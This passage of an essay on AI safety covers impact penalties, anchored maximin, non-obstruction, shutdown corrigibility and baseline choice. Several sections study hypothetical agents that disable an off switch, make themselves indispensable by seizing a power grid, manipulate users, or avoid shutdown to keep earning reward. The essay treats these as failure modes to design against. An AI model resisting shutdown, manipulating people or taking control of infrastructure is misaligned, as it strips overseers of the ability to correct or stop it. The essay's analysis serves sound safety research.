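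Both penalties depend on what the agent could achieve, whereas anchored maximin depends on what happens. If a robot moves a vase from a table to a shelf, it can still put the vase back, so the penalty is small. But if the vase is better on the table according to one hypothesis, anchored maximin counts that loss in full. The argument from irreversible harm therefore fits impact measures better than anchored maximin.

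### Tests in simulated worlds

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in *SafeLife*, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. In one task, the agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas while other cells appear at random. The task reward does not depend on the green patterns already on the grid. The researchers measured side effects by comparing these patterns at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

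The AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without the penalty, and caused 39% of that agent's side effects. On three tasks without random events, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the other agent's side effects, though it earned less reward than the other agent on the second task. All scores come from the environments the agents trained in.

The agent had only one auxiliary goal, the output of a neural network that had learned to compress what the agent saw while moving at random. With one goal, the average change and the largest change are the same, so these results don't show whether averaging is better than taking the worst case. The results with four and eight goals surprised the researchers, because in simpler worlds more goals had reduced side effects. When they raised the final value of $\lambda$ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

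Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on small grids. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50, and each move costs 1. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it aside, where the agent can still move it. The short route scored 0 and the longer one scored 1. An agent without a penalty scored 0. So did an agent penalised for being unable to return to the baseline state, because either push makes that state unreachable. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1, as did agents with a penalty like AUP's. However, the researchers chose $\beta$ using a performance score that reflects the designer's true preferences, which a designer normally can't measure.

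Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, doubt that these methods are ready for the real world. The agent has to learn its auxiliary values by exploring, and could cause harm while doing so. If it learns them in a simulator instead, they may be wrong outside it. Its predictions of delayed effects also become unreliable when it can see only part of its surroundings. Schimpf and Fluri argue for these points but report no experiments of their own.

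### Three rules, three choices

Suppose the gains in the four-option example are also changes in what the agent could achieve for two auxiliary goals. The next table adds a task reward for each option and gives both penalties a weight of 1.

| Option | Gain under $u_1$ | Gain under $u_2$ | Task reward | Lowest gain | Task reward minus average absolute change | Task reward minus average decrease |
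|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| A | 12 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | **3** |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | **2** | −1 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 2 |

Under anchored maximin, the agent picks B, which helps both goals. An AUP-style penalty counts these improvements as an average change of 3, which outweighs B's task reward, so the agent does nothing. With a penalty on decreases alone, like relative reachability's, the agent picks A.

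Penalising improvements seems odd. In the comments on a 2018 post about AUP by Alexander Turner (as TurnTrout), one reader asked why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it. Another thought the penalty could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires.

The reason to penalise increases as well as decreases is that an agent with more ability to achieve its goals may be harder to control. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost every goal. Penalising only decreases leaves this increase unpenalised, while penalising absolute changes penalises it heavily. Turner and colleagues compared the two penalties on five small grids, each designed to reveal a different side effect. AUP passed all five, but a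 version that penalised only decreases failed one by disabling an off switch. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same pattern in an off-switch test with inaction as the baseline.

Anchored maximin can protect the off switch without penalising improvements, because its hypotheses are about how good the results are, not how much the agent can do. If the agent's task is harmful under one of them, carrying on is worse than shutdown under that hypothesis, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the task is harmful under none of them, the rule may let the agent disable the switch. AUP doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right hypothesis.

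Averaging an impact penalty over many goals can also permit a large loss to one of them. Suppose an action has a task reward of 1, reduces one goal by 50 and leaves 99 others unchanged. The average change is 0.5, so an agent with a penalty weight of 1 takes the action. Adding more unaffected goals makes the penalty even smaller, and with 999 of them it would be only 0.05. Anchored maximin rejects the action because its lowest gain is −50, and adding hypotheses can never raise that minimum.

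Turner and colleagues expect that large losses will rarely be confined to one goal. Broken equipment, for example, interferes with many uses of a factory. In their grid tests, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that the agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Harm to something that few of the auxiliary goals depend on could still have little effect on the average.

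Under either penalty, a large enough task reward can also justify a loss. This is partly deliberate. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. If its designers forbid it to make the starting state unreachable, it can never break an egg, however much people want the omelette. With a penalty instead, a large reward can justify breaking eggs, while saving a little time doesn't justify breaking a vase. But if the shortcut past the vase were worth as much as the omelette, the agent would break the vase too. Anchored maximin also allows irreversible actions, but its choice depends on whether any hypothesis ranks the broken eggs and the omelette below the intact eggs.

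TurnTrout's post also explains why AUP cannot forbid all change. If the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, any action that affects how well the agent can do its task also affects its ability to achieve some other goal. A ban on all such changes would therefore rule out every useful action.

The weight on the penalty determines how much loss the agent accepts. In the four-option example, the agent with the absolute-change penalty picks A if the weight is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and N if it is higher. With the penalty on decreases, the agent picks A if the weight is below 2 and is indifferent between B and C if it is above 2. This agent never prefers doing nothing, however large the weight, because B and C reduce neither goal. A very heavy penalty on decreases therefore works almost like a strict no-loss condition, and the agent uses the task reward to choose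 among the options that meet it.

### Non-obstruction

AUP uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, which are harder to calculate. *Non-obstruction*, which Turner proposed in 2020, concerns people's abilities directly. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal $g$ in the set, people do at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

$$V_g(\text{on}) \ge V_g(\text{off}).$$

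Here $V_g$ is the value that people with goal $g$ would achieve by acting on that goal, given what the AI does. Anchored maximin guarantees the same kind of inequality for each hypothesis, but non-obstruction is a test of an AI's effects rather than a rule for how the AI should choose.

Suppose a town might want a park or a road on the same piece of land. The two goals are exact opposites, so anything worth 5 under one is worth −5 under the other.

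| AI | Result if people want a park | Result if people want a road |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 | 3 |
| Always builds a park | 5 | −5 |
| Builds what people ask for | 5 | 5 |
| Gives people money, then shuts down | 4 | 4 |

The AI that always builds a park obstructs people who want a road. The other two AIs pass the test, although the goals are opposites. Earlier, anchored maximin could not improve on the baseline when the hypothesis set contained both $v$ and $-v$. That argument assumed that the outcome is the same whichever hypothesis is correct. In the town, people who want a park ask for something different from people who want a road, so both can gain. Anchored maximin can also approve these two AIs if its forecast under each hypothesis includes people acting on the values in that hypothesis.

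Counting people's responses also covers manipulation without requiring a definition of it. If an AI persuades the town to build a park whatever people originally wanted, the result for those who wanted a road falls to about −5, and the AI fails the test. But whether an AI passes also depends on how competent people are. An AI might help skilled users and harm everyone else, so a designer who assumes that people will use it perfectly could approve one that leaves less skilled users worse off.

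Non-obstruction is as strict as anchored maximin about small losses. Suppose an AI advises the town to hold a vote before building, which raises the value from 3 to 5 if people want a park but lowers it from 3 to 2.9 if they want a road. The AI fails the test because of the small loss under the road goal. A designer could allow losses of up to 5%, but the percentage lost depends on the zero point. If we add 100 to every value under the road goal, the loss shrinks from about 3% to 0.1%, and even a loss of 5 would pass. A fixed tolerance would avoid this problem, but it would still depend on the goal's scale.

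### Obedience and vigilance

Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason to want corrigible AI, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt (2023) tested these ideas mathematically for shutdown in *Human Control*. In their model, an AI acts, a person then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI decides how to respond.

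The AI is *obedient* if it would certainly shut down whenever the person asked, even in situations where she wouldn't ask. The person is *vigilant* if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can see, letting the AI continue has a worse expected result than shutting it down. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. Whether she is vigilant depends partly on the AI, which could deceive her or withhold information.

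Carey and Everitt represent a change of mind by changing the person's utility function and her behaviour together. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, it does at least as well as shutdown. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

The first half of the proof shows that the policy can't do worse than shutdown on average. If continuing would be worse, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and it does, so the result is the same as shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. In the second half, Carey and Everitt show that if a policy is disobedient or undermines vigilance, some change in the person's values and behaviour makes it do worse than shutdown, by as much as one likes.

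An AI can serve people's actual values well and still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still shuts down when it should, because it has inferred what she wants. But if her values changed so that she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, its expected value would be −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

Turner's baseline is never switching the AI on, while Carey and Everitt's theorem uses shutting it down after it has already acted. An AI could exploit the shutdown baseline by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a power grid, so that shutting it down would be worth −10 and letting it continue −4. Continuing is better than shutdown, but both are worse than never having switched the AI on, which is worth 0.

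To rule this out, Carey and Everitt add a third condition, *caution*, which requires that shutting the AI down has an expected value of at least zero. They interpret zero as a neutral level of utility. If an AI is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, its expected value is at least zero. The power-grid AI is not cautious, because its shutdown is worth −10.

Caution and vigilance both depend on the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could have the AI maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest that AUP and similar penalties could encourage caution without this knowledge, by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or training the AI to explain the plan's consequences. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

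Obedience may be easier to train. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to construct goals that give an AI no reason to resist updates. Training scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates, so the AI gains nothing by preventing them. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came.

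## What counts as doing nothing

In the earlier power-grid example, shutting the AI down was worse than never having switched it on, yet either could count as doing nothing. Researchers who study side effects have proposed several definitions, and the same agent can behave quite differently under each.

### Five baselines

Suppose the agent starts in state $s_0$ and has now reached state $s_{t-1}$. Let $\varnothing$ be an action that does nothing for one step.

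- *Initial state*: $s_0$ itself, as if the world had stood still.
- *Never switched on*: the world as it would be if nobody had managed to turn the agent on.
- *Inaction from the start*: the state at time $t$ if the agent had taken $\varnothing$ at every step since $s_0$.
- *Inaction from the present step*, or *stepwise inaction*: the state that follows $s_{t-1}$ if the agent takes $\varnothing$ now. Everything it has already done stays in place.
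- *Safe default policy*: the result of following a policy that keeps a running system safe, such as staying on the road, either from the start or from the present step.

The second and third baselines can differ because an agent may affect people just by being there, as an idle security robot affects shoplifters. If the baseline is the initial state, the agent subtracts the value of a world that stays as it was, even though such a world may be impossible to bring about.

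Krakovna and colleagues compare baselines using two conveyor belts. One carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The other carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. They also discuss a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver lets go of the wheel.

| Baseline | Vase | Meal | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Intact, on the belt | Uneaten | Where the drive began |
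| Never switched on | Broken | Eaten | Parked, or with a person driving |
| Inaction from the start | Broken | Eaten | Parked, or crashed if already moving |
| Inaction from the present step | Broken, unless the agent has already moved it | Eaten, unless the agent has already moved it | Crashed |
| Safe default policy | Broken, unless the policy rescues vases | Eaten | Still on the road |

### Interference

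If the baseline is the initial state, changes that other people make also count as departures from it. The meal was uneaten at the start, so an agent penalized for departing from the baseline has a reason to take it away, which is called *interference*. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, agents with relative reachability or an AUP-style penalty took the meal off the belt when the baseline was the initial state. With either inaction baseline, they almost always left it alone, because the person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

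Interference can persist when gains are signed and the agent considers the worst case. Suppose the person's meal is worth 1 under $u_1$, and having the dish left over is worth 1 under $u_2$. The initial state is then worth 0 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$.

| Option | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Lowest gain over the initial state | Lowest gain over inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the person eat | 1 | 0 | −1 | **0** |
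| Take the dish away | 0 | 1 | **0** | −1 |

The agent takes the dish if it measures losses from the initial state, because letting the person eat is then a loss under $u_2$. If it measures losses from inaction, it leaves the dish, because taking it is then a loss under $u_1$.

With an inaction baseline, an agent using anchored maximin interferes only if interfering is better than doing nothing under every hypothesis. This protects the person's meal if some hypothesis values it. But if the designers considered only leftovers when choosing the hypotheses, the agent takes the dish whichever baseline they choose.

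*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with its task reward set to zero, some policy earns more from the remaining reward than the baseline policy does. Under this definition, anchored maximin has such an incentive whenever some option's lowest gain is positive. The definition doesn't distinguish between taking someone's lunch and rescuing a vase that everyone wants to keep.

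Their own method rewards the agent for preserving its ability to complete possible future tasks. To prevent interference, it gives credit for a task only if a second, imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state could complete it too. Taking the sushi then earns nothing, because the second agent would find it already eaten. The agent interfered once per episode without this filter and never with it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. The filter ignores any improvement on the baseline, so it also removes the credit for rescuing something that would otherwise be lost.

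### Offsetting

Using inaction from the start as the baseline creates a different problem with the vase. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. A penalty on departures gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent did this under every penalty that counted improvements as well as losses.

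*Offsetting* means undoing one's own effects to match the baseline. With signed gains, an intact vase counts in the agent's favour under any hypothesis on which it is better than a broken one. The agent would put the vase back where it will break only if a broken vase is better under some hypothesis, perhaps because the owner meant to scrap it.

Suppose keeping the vase intact gains 1 under $u_1$ and loses 1 under $u_2$. The agent scores each option by its lowest gain, plus a task reward of 3 if it removes the vase. Keeping the vase scores −1 + 3 = 2, while putting it back afterwards scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent lets it break. Without $u_2$, keeping the vase would score 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent would keep it. With $u_2$ but no task reward, the agent would have no reason to touch the vase. Offsetting in this example needs both a hypothesis under which the baseline outcome is better and a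 reward that the agent keeps after undoing its work.

One remedy is to change that reward. Victoria Krakovna (2020, under the username Vika), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, suggests rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, such as every state with an intact vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Some tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing the task has a reason to avoid shutdown.

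Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting without changing the reward, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact. It also helps over long periods. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can seriously harm people who have made decisions based on it. Anchored maximin with inaction from the start would count that harm, but only under hypotheses that give those people's losses some weight.

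### Delayed effects

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it reaches the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. A penalty that compares only the current state with the stepwise baseline therefore misses the damage. Researchers usually fix this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing after dropping the vase, and comparing that with what happens if the agent never drops it. Anchored maximin doesn't need this fix if its gains are differences in long-run value, which already account for the vase breaking.

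In a harder example, from Vika, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it is moving, it continues by default at the same speed towards a red light and a pedestrian. Suppose $u_1$ depends only on how early the car arrives, while $u_2$ also depends on what happens to the pedestrian.

| Plan | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Lowest gain over staying parked | Lowest gain over continuing at speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
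| Drive through the light | 10 | −90 | −90 | **0** |
| Stop, then drive on | 9 | 9 | **9** | −1 |

An agent that measures gains from the parked car stops at the light, but one that measures them from the present step doesn't brake, because stopping loses 1 under $u_1$, even though it gains 99 under $u_2$. Signed gains count saving the pedestrian in favor of stopping, but that can't outweigh the lost minute under $u_1$.

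An agent with a stepwise impact penalty fails for a slightly different reason. It is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Braking is a form of offsetting because it undoes the acceleration, so a baseline that removes every reason to offset also removes a reason to brake.

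### When letting go is dangerous

Stepwise inaction is a poor baseline on the winding road because doing nothing there leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would spill it anyway.

Anchored maximin can lead to the same mistake. In the next table, both hypotheses rank a crash last, but $u_2$ assigns it a much lower value in its own units.

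| Option | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Lowest gain over letting go | Lowest gain over following the road slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let go of the wheel | −100 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,007 |
| Follow the road slowly | 7 | 7 | 107 | 0 |
| Hurry and spill the coffee | 10 | 5 | **110** | −2 |
| Speed up a little | 8 | 8 | 108 | **1** |

With a crash as the baseline, every way of staying on the road is a huge gain. The gain is always smallest under $u_1$, where a crash is less bad, so the spilled coffee doesn't affect the choice even though it lowers $u_2$. With slow driving as the baseline, hurrying is a loss under $u_2$, and the agent speeds up only a little.

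Inaction from the start may be no safer. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent might take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, so doing nothing could cause a crash. They argue that the baseline should be a safe policy, which experts could design for a particular task, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to describe what happens by default, safe or not, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it didn't cause. That makes sense for measuring side effects, but if the default is a crash, a guarantee that the agent will do no worse is of very little use.

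Neither position gives a way to find the right default. Krakovna and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen it, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise describes AUP as starting from a given baseline action.

### Improving on the default one step at a time

With a suitable default, an agent can check its actions individually and still get a guarantee for its whole policy. Let $V_i^b(s)$ be the long-run value, under hypothesis $i$, of following the default $b$ from state $s$. Let $Q_i^b(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then returning to the default. Suppose the agent takes only actions for which

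$$Q_i^b(s,a) \ge V_i^b(s) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Then its policy $\pi$ is at least as good as the default under every hypothesis.

To prove this, fix a hypothesis $i$ and let $W_k$ be the expected value of following $\pi$ for $k$ steps and the default afterwards. If the agent follows $\pi$ for one more step before returning to the default, the value changes by

$$W_{k+1} - W_k = \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_i^b(s_k,a_k) - V_i^b(s_k)\bigr] \ge 0,$$

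where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. So $W_k$ never falls as $k$ grows. It starts at $W_0 = V_i^b(s_0)$ and, if rewards are bounded, approaches the value of following $\pi$ forever. Therefore

$$V_i^\pi(s_0) \ge V_i^b(s_0).$$

The same argument works for each hypothesis. For a single reward function, this is the *policy improvement theorem*, a standard result in reinforcement learning.

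The agent always has a permitted move, because it can follow the default for another step. The guarantee still holds if people hand control back to the default after any number $k$ of steps, because the expected value is then $W_k$, which is at least $W_0$ under every hypothesis.

The drawback is that the agent can't take a step that would be harmful unless a second step followed. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Suppose opening the door and then doing nothing is worth 0 under $u_1$ and −5 under $u_2$, while opening it, closing it and going to the store is worth 3 under both. Staying at home is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, the gains over the default are as follows.

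| Step | Gain under $u_1$ | Gain under $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0 | −5 |
| Close it and go to the store | 3 | 8 |
| Whole plan | 3 | 3 |

The stepwise rule forbids opening the door, so the agent stays at home even though the whole plan is better under both hypotheses. For the same reason, it would never drive away from the kerb if its default were to let go of the wheel.

The agent could instead treat opening and closing the door as a single move. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise of this kind, in which an agent compares a short plan with doing nothing over the same period. It can then undo temporary effects within that period, though it may miss effects that appear later. It also loses some protection against interruptions, because someone could stop it while the door is open.

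A better default can help without lengthening the plan. If the default is to close any door the agent has opened, then opening the door and returning to the default leaves the vase intact. Opening the door is no longer a loss, so the rule permits it. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default at each step. That policy would encode what normally happens, and AUP could then be seen as improving on it.

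### Predicting the world without the agent

Every baseline except the initial state requires a prediction about something that doesn't happen. This is easy in simple experiments. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and in their later paper the agent estimated this from its own experience.

The prediction is harder when people adapt to the agent. Suppose a hospital has used an AI to schedule appointments for ten years. Without it, the hospital might have hired more clerks or bought another system, and the never-switched-on baseline depends on which it would have done. The stepwise baseline, in which the AI stops today, requires a shorter forecast. But it includes the disruption that results from the hospital's reliance on the AI, because the hospital now has no clerks to take over.

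*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) defines the never-switched-on baseline precisely by making the AI's activation depend on a signal. The signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the AI's forecast of the world given that the signal fails.

If it did fail, people would probably try again. Suppose they have a 90% chance of succeeding later, and the agent predicts that the version they switch on will cause a loss of 50 under $u_2$. The baseline is then worth −45 under $u_2$, compared with 0 if the AI stayed off permanently. The agent could choose a policy that loses 45 under $u_2$ and still do no worse than the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could have the AI disregard later attempts to switch it on, but they leave the details to other work.

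The baseline also depends on how we model the AI's failure to turn on. Suppose the gas blocks the signal one time in a million, but a power cut, which would also keep the AI off, happens one time in 10,000. If the AI stayed off, the chance that there was a power cut is about 99%, so a baseline conditional on the AI staying off is mostly a forecast of a world with a power cut. A counterfactual baseline would instead assume that the signal was blocked, without making a power cut any more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein use the conditional version for simplicity but note that the counterfactual one may be preferable. They also propose sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on. People would then behave the same way in both cases until the AI's own decisions affected them.

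Even a correct forecast can be too detailed. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. If the AI can't tell which breakfast favours which candidate, the election adds nothing to its expected gains. But if it can tell, and a win for Bob is much better under one hypothesis, then an AI following anchored maximin rejects the apricots whenever Bob would have won by default.

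If an agent could trace the effects of every action on the weather, or on who meets whom, its hypotheses would disagree about some effect of almost anything it did. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem for impact penalties, where better predictions can push an agent towards doing nothing. They don't recommend making the agent worse at prediction, because it needs good predictions to avoid causing harm.

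## What judgements the choice of baseline contains

In the four-option example, anchored maximin rejects A when the baseline is doing nothing, because A loses 2 under $u_2$. Suppose instead that the agent is already carrying out A, and its designers treat A as the baseline.

| Option | Gain over A under $u_1$ | Gain over A under $u_2$ | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | −12 | 2 | −12 |
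| A | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| B | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| C | −6 | 3 | −6 |

The agent now keeps A, although neither the options nor the hypotheses have changed. Losses under $u_1$ rule out every alternative, regardless of the gains under $u_2$.

B or C would be just as secure as A if it were the baseline. An option can displace the baseline only if it is better under every hypothesis, and no option is better than A, B or C under both. A designer could therefore get any of the three chosen by naming it the baseline.

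### The case for the status quo

A designer might defend using the status quo as the baseline on three grounds. Worst-case comparison needs a zero, and the status quo is observable, so nobody has to invent one. It also favours no hypothesis about which values are right, because it existed before anyone asked. Finally, making things worse is graver than failing to improve them, so an agent should measure losses from the current state.

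Worst-case comparison needs a zero point, but minimax regret and the worst-to-best convention both provide one without requiring a default option. The need for a zero point is therefore no reason to prefer the status quo.

Being able to observe the present state helps less than it seems to, because a baseline's long-run value is still a forecast and people must decide which features of the present matter. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, notes that different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria. In 1985, for example, Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula with a sweeter one but kept the brand. Whether a customer who bought the new drink was staying with the status quo depends on whether we define the status quo by brand or by taste. A designer who picks one description has already made a judgement about what is valuable.

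### Whether the status quo is neutral

Anchored maximin applies the same test to every hypothesis, but it favours the baseline over the other options. If the hypotheses rank the baseline differently, favouring it also favours some hypotheses over others.

Political theorists have had the same dispute about voting. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* (1962) that if reaching agreement cost nothing, a rational person would always want political decisions to require everyone's consent, because only unanimity minimises the costs she can expect from other people's collective decisions.

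Rae (1975) replies that consensual decision is logically impossible. If nine people want a new law and one doesn't, a unanimity rule keeps the old law. That is also a decision, and the nine have not consented to it. In the United States Senate, opponents of civil rights laws kept existing arrangements in place by using the filibuster, which takes a supermajority to end, so the rule protected one minority at the expense of another.

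The authority of the status quo is hard to justify by saying that people once agreed to it. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan acknowledges that his account of how rights emerge from agreement applies only to a community whose members live forever. People born later never made the agreement. An appeal to consent is even harder to make for value hypotheses, because they can't agree to anything.

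In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), Sunstein argues that government inaction is not neutral. The title refers to a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein says the Court of that period treated the existing distribution of wealth as natural and government inaction as the baseline, so laws to help workers looked like interference. But that distribution depended on property and contract law, which the government had made and was enforcing. A government that declines to set a minimum wage still enforces the rules under which employers and workers bargain, so it is choosing between two sets of rules rather than doing nothing.

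The objection applies directly to anchored maximin. Suppose a minimum wage law gains 3 under a hypothesis that values workers' incomes and loses 1 under one that values freedom of contract. If there is no such law, the rule rules out passing it because of the loss of 1. If the law is already in force, the rule rules out repeal because of the loss of 3. The decision therefore depends on whether an earlier government passed the law.

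In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, David Bernstein examines Sunstein's historical claims, including whether the Court later changed course because of its mistake about inaction. Sunstein replied that his article wasn't a work of legal history. The argument about baselines doesn't depend on the history, because the distribution of wealth would still depend on the law even if no judge had thought it was natural.

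Changing existing rules can harm people who have planned around them, so a defender of the status quo can accept all this and still value stability. But a good forecast already includes that harm in the gains and losses under each hypothesis, so it doesn't justify an additional advantage for the baseline.

### Making things worse and failing to improve them

Rae also points out that the case for unanimity depends on the assumption that an unwanted policy harms a person much more than the lack of a policy she needs. If the two harms are equal, majority rule does better. Anchored maximin depends on a stronger version of the same assumption, since no gain under one hypothesis, however large, can justify any loss under another.

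Even if losses are worse than missed gains, that doesn't tell us which baseline to use, because an outcome is a loss only relative to some baseline. Moving from A to B is a loss of 8 under $u_1$, and moving from B to A is a loss of 4 under $u_2$. Giving losses more weight therefore supports staying at whichever of the two the agent starts from.

A change of wording alone can move the reference point. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% chose it. The first description presents the outcome as a gain relative to everyone dying, and the second as a loss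 relative to no one dying.

Actual experience has a similar effect. In a Californian survey, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with very reliable service chose to keep it, and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58% chose to keep their service and 6% chose the more reliable one. An AI that inferred value hypotheses from either group's answers would learn preferences that already favour that group's status quo, and using the status quo as the baseline would favour it a second time.

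Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* is a way to detect an unjustified preference of this kind. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that decreasing it would too, she has to explain why the current level can't be improved. Usually only a few levels are better than the levels just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were among them. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it by safe means, and most of them would oppose lowering it too.

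Some defences of the status quo pass the test. Evolution may have brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. The United States might be better off with metric units, but not by enough to justify the cost of switching. Bostrom and Ord also consider the argument that change is risky, but they think uncertainty favours the status quo only if a change's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

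An agent using anchored maximin can fail the test without believing that it is at an optimum. Suppose a dial has settings from 0 to 10, $u_1$ equals the setting, and $u_2$ equals 10 minus the setting. Whether the dial starts at 3 or 7, the agent refuses to move it in either direction. Neither setting is best under either hypothesis. The agent has a reason to reject each move, but only the starting position explains the dial's final setting.

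Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* makes this harder to defend. In the test, a poison in the water supply is about to reduce everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent gene therapy to offset the damage. Years later, the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were originally. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. They argue that it would therefore also have been good to raise intelligence by the same amount if there had never been a poison.

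Suppose higher intelligence is better by 1 under $u_1$ and worse by 1 under $u_2$, perhaps because it leads to more dangerous weapons. With inaction as the baseline, the agent refuses to add poison, because that loses 1 under $u_1$. In the world without poison, it refuses the gene therapy, because that loses 1 under $u_2$. It accepts higher intelligence in one world and rejects it in the other, although both hypotheses rank the outcomes the same way in each. (With the initial state as the baseline, the agent would add the poison.)

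The agent's designers could reply that the agent's conduct is consistent, because in both worlds it refuses to impose a change that is worse under some hypothesis. This reply is coherent, but it depends on a moral distinction between causing a result and allowing it. Many moral theories reject that distinction, and some of them may be in the hypothesis set.

### Reasons to keep what exists

Nebel defends some bias towards the status quo, though he doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to keep something. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right at no cost. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive on the left now.

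His defence relies on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God allows Job's children to be killed and later gives him ten more. As Nebel says, Job has reason to regret the replacement, however good the new children are. Cohen thought that valuing a work of art or an institution can resemble loving a person in this respect.

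The principle gives opponents of enhancement a partial answer to the reversal test. Raising or lowering human intelligence might damage existing ways of life, so there can be a reason to reject both changes even if the current level isn't the best one. Nebel considers the answer only partial because the reasons for a change may still be stronger.

If Cohen is right, designers can include the value of preserving things in the hypotheses, so that the agent's choice depends on how strong the reason to preserve something is. Suppose that A, B and C would each destroy an old building that doing nothing would preserve, and that preserving it is worth an extra 3 under both $u_1$ and $u_2$. B's gains over doing nothing fall from 4 and 2 to 1 and −1, and C's fall from 6 and 1 to 3 and −2, so the agent does nothing. If preserving the building is worth only 1, B's gains are 3 and 1, and the agent still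 chooses B.

But including the building's value doesn't settle which baseline to use. If the building is worth 3 and A is the baseline, doing nothing gains 5 under $u_2$ but loses 9 under $u_1$, so the agent still chooses A and destroys the building. Cohen's principle can also support intervention, because it gives an agent a reason to save a valuable thing that is about to be destroyed, while letting it be destroyed scores zero under an inaction baseline.

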